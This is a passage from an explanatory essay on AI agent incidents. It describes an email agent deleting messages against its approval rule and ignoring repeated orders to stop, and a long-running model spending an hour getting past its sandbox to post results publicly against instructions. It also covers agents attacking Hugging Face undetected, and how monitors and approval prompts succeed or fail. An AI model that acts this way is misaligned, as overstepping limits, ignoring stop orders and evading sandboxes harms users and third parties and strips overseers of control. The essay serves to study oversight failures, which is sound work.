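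Yue had kept every decision about deletion for herself. She was also watching, and screenshots show her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and ended its processes. This worked because it didn't depend on how the model responded to her messages.

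Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she asked about this inbox. That makes her explanation more plausible, because if compaction dropped only the restriction, what remained would have looked like more of the same job.

The agent's own explanation seems to contradict Yue's. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she asked it afterwards whether it remembered it was supposed to wait for her approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But a model's description of its past behaviour is poor evidence of the cause. Yue's question had just repeated the rule, so the agent could have given this answer even if the rule had been missing from its context during the deletions.

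Another possible cause is an instruction to "be proactive" left in the agent's files. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says that she had earlier removed every such instruction she could find but may have missed one. She had not worked that part out. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, although the agent claimed to have trashed or archived hundreds.

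Yue had asked for a human check that would have prevented the harm, but her instruction existed only in the conversation and was lost in compaction. If the agent had had read-only access to her email, losing the instruction would have done no damage. The agent later wrote the rule into a memory file, which should help it survive the next compaction but still relies on the model to obey it.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident after the same process had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because an agent that breaks a rule in one session out of ten still has about a 4% chance of completing 30 sessions without breaking it (0.9³⁰). If the small inbox never triggered compaction, even 1,000 good sessions would not have shown how the agent behaves after compaction.

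Her first post has had close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026). The weeks in which the agent behaved well did not get similar attention, so the fame of the case doesn't show how common such failures are.

### A result posted to the wrong place

An agent can also have the right instruction in its context and follow a different one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, OpenAI had it work on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

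The model found a better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. Instead, it followed the competition's instructions to submit results publicly and opened a pull request on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, was supposed to prevent outside access.

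OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by another company's model. The harm was small because the information was a useful technique and the others gave credit for it. If the request had contained confidential data, closing it would also have been too late to keep others from seeing the data.

A person asked to approve the post would probably have refused, since it plainly conflicted with the original instruction. But an approval prompt protects the user only if the agent can't act without triggering it, and the model spent an hour getting past a sandbox that was meant to be stricter than a prompt. Earlier models gave up at the same point. Somebody watching the run would have had that hour to notice that the agent was trying to do something it shouldn't.

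OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them on this skill kept them better behaved for longer. OpenAI doesn't claim that forgetting caused the public post, and the competing instruction is enough to explain it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole run, since steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something the user would never approve. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to look. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though it gives no counts. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor. In one of those cases, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop, and the command did no damage only because it timed out.

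### A week before anyone at OpenAI knew

OpenAI discovered a much more serious incident only after it was over. From 11 to 13 July 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

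OpenAI had the power to shut the agents down, but this did not help Hugging Face during the attack because nobody at OpenAI had connected the agents to it. An alert on the first day could have limited the damage, but a review after the run had finished could only explain how it happened.

Newton (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that OpenAI did not have to publish as much detail as it did, and that it also chose to give outside researchers access. Other companies could keep similar incidents private or fail to notice them, so the number of public reports is weak evidence of how often agents cause them.
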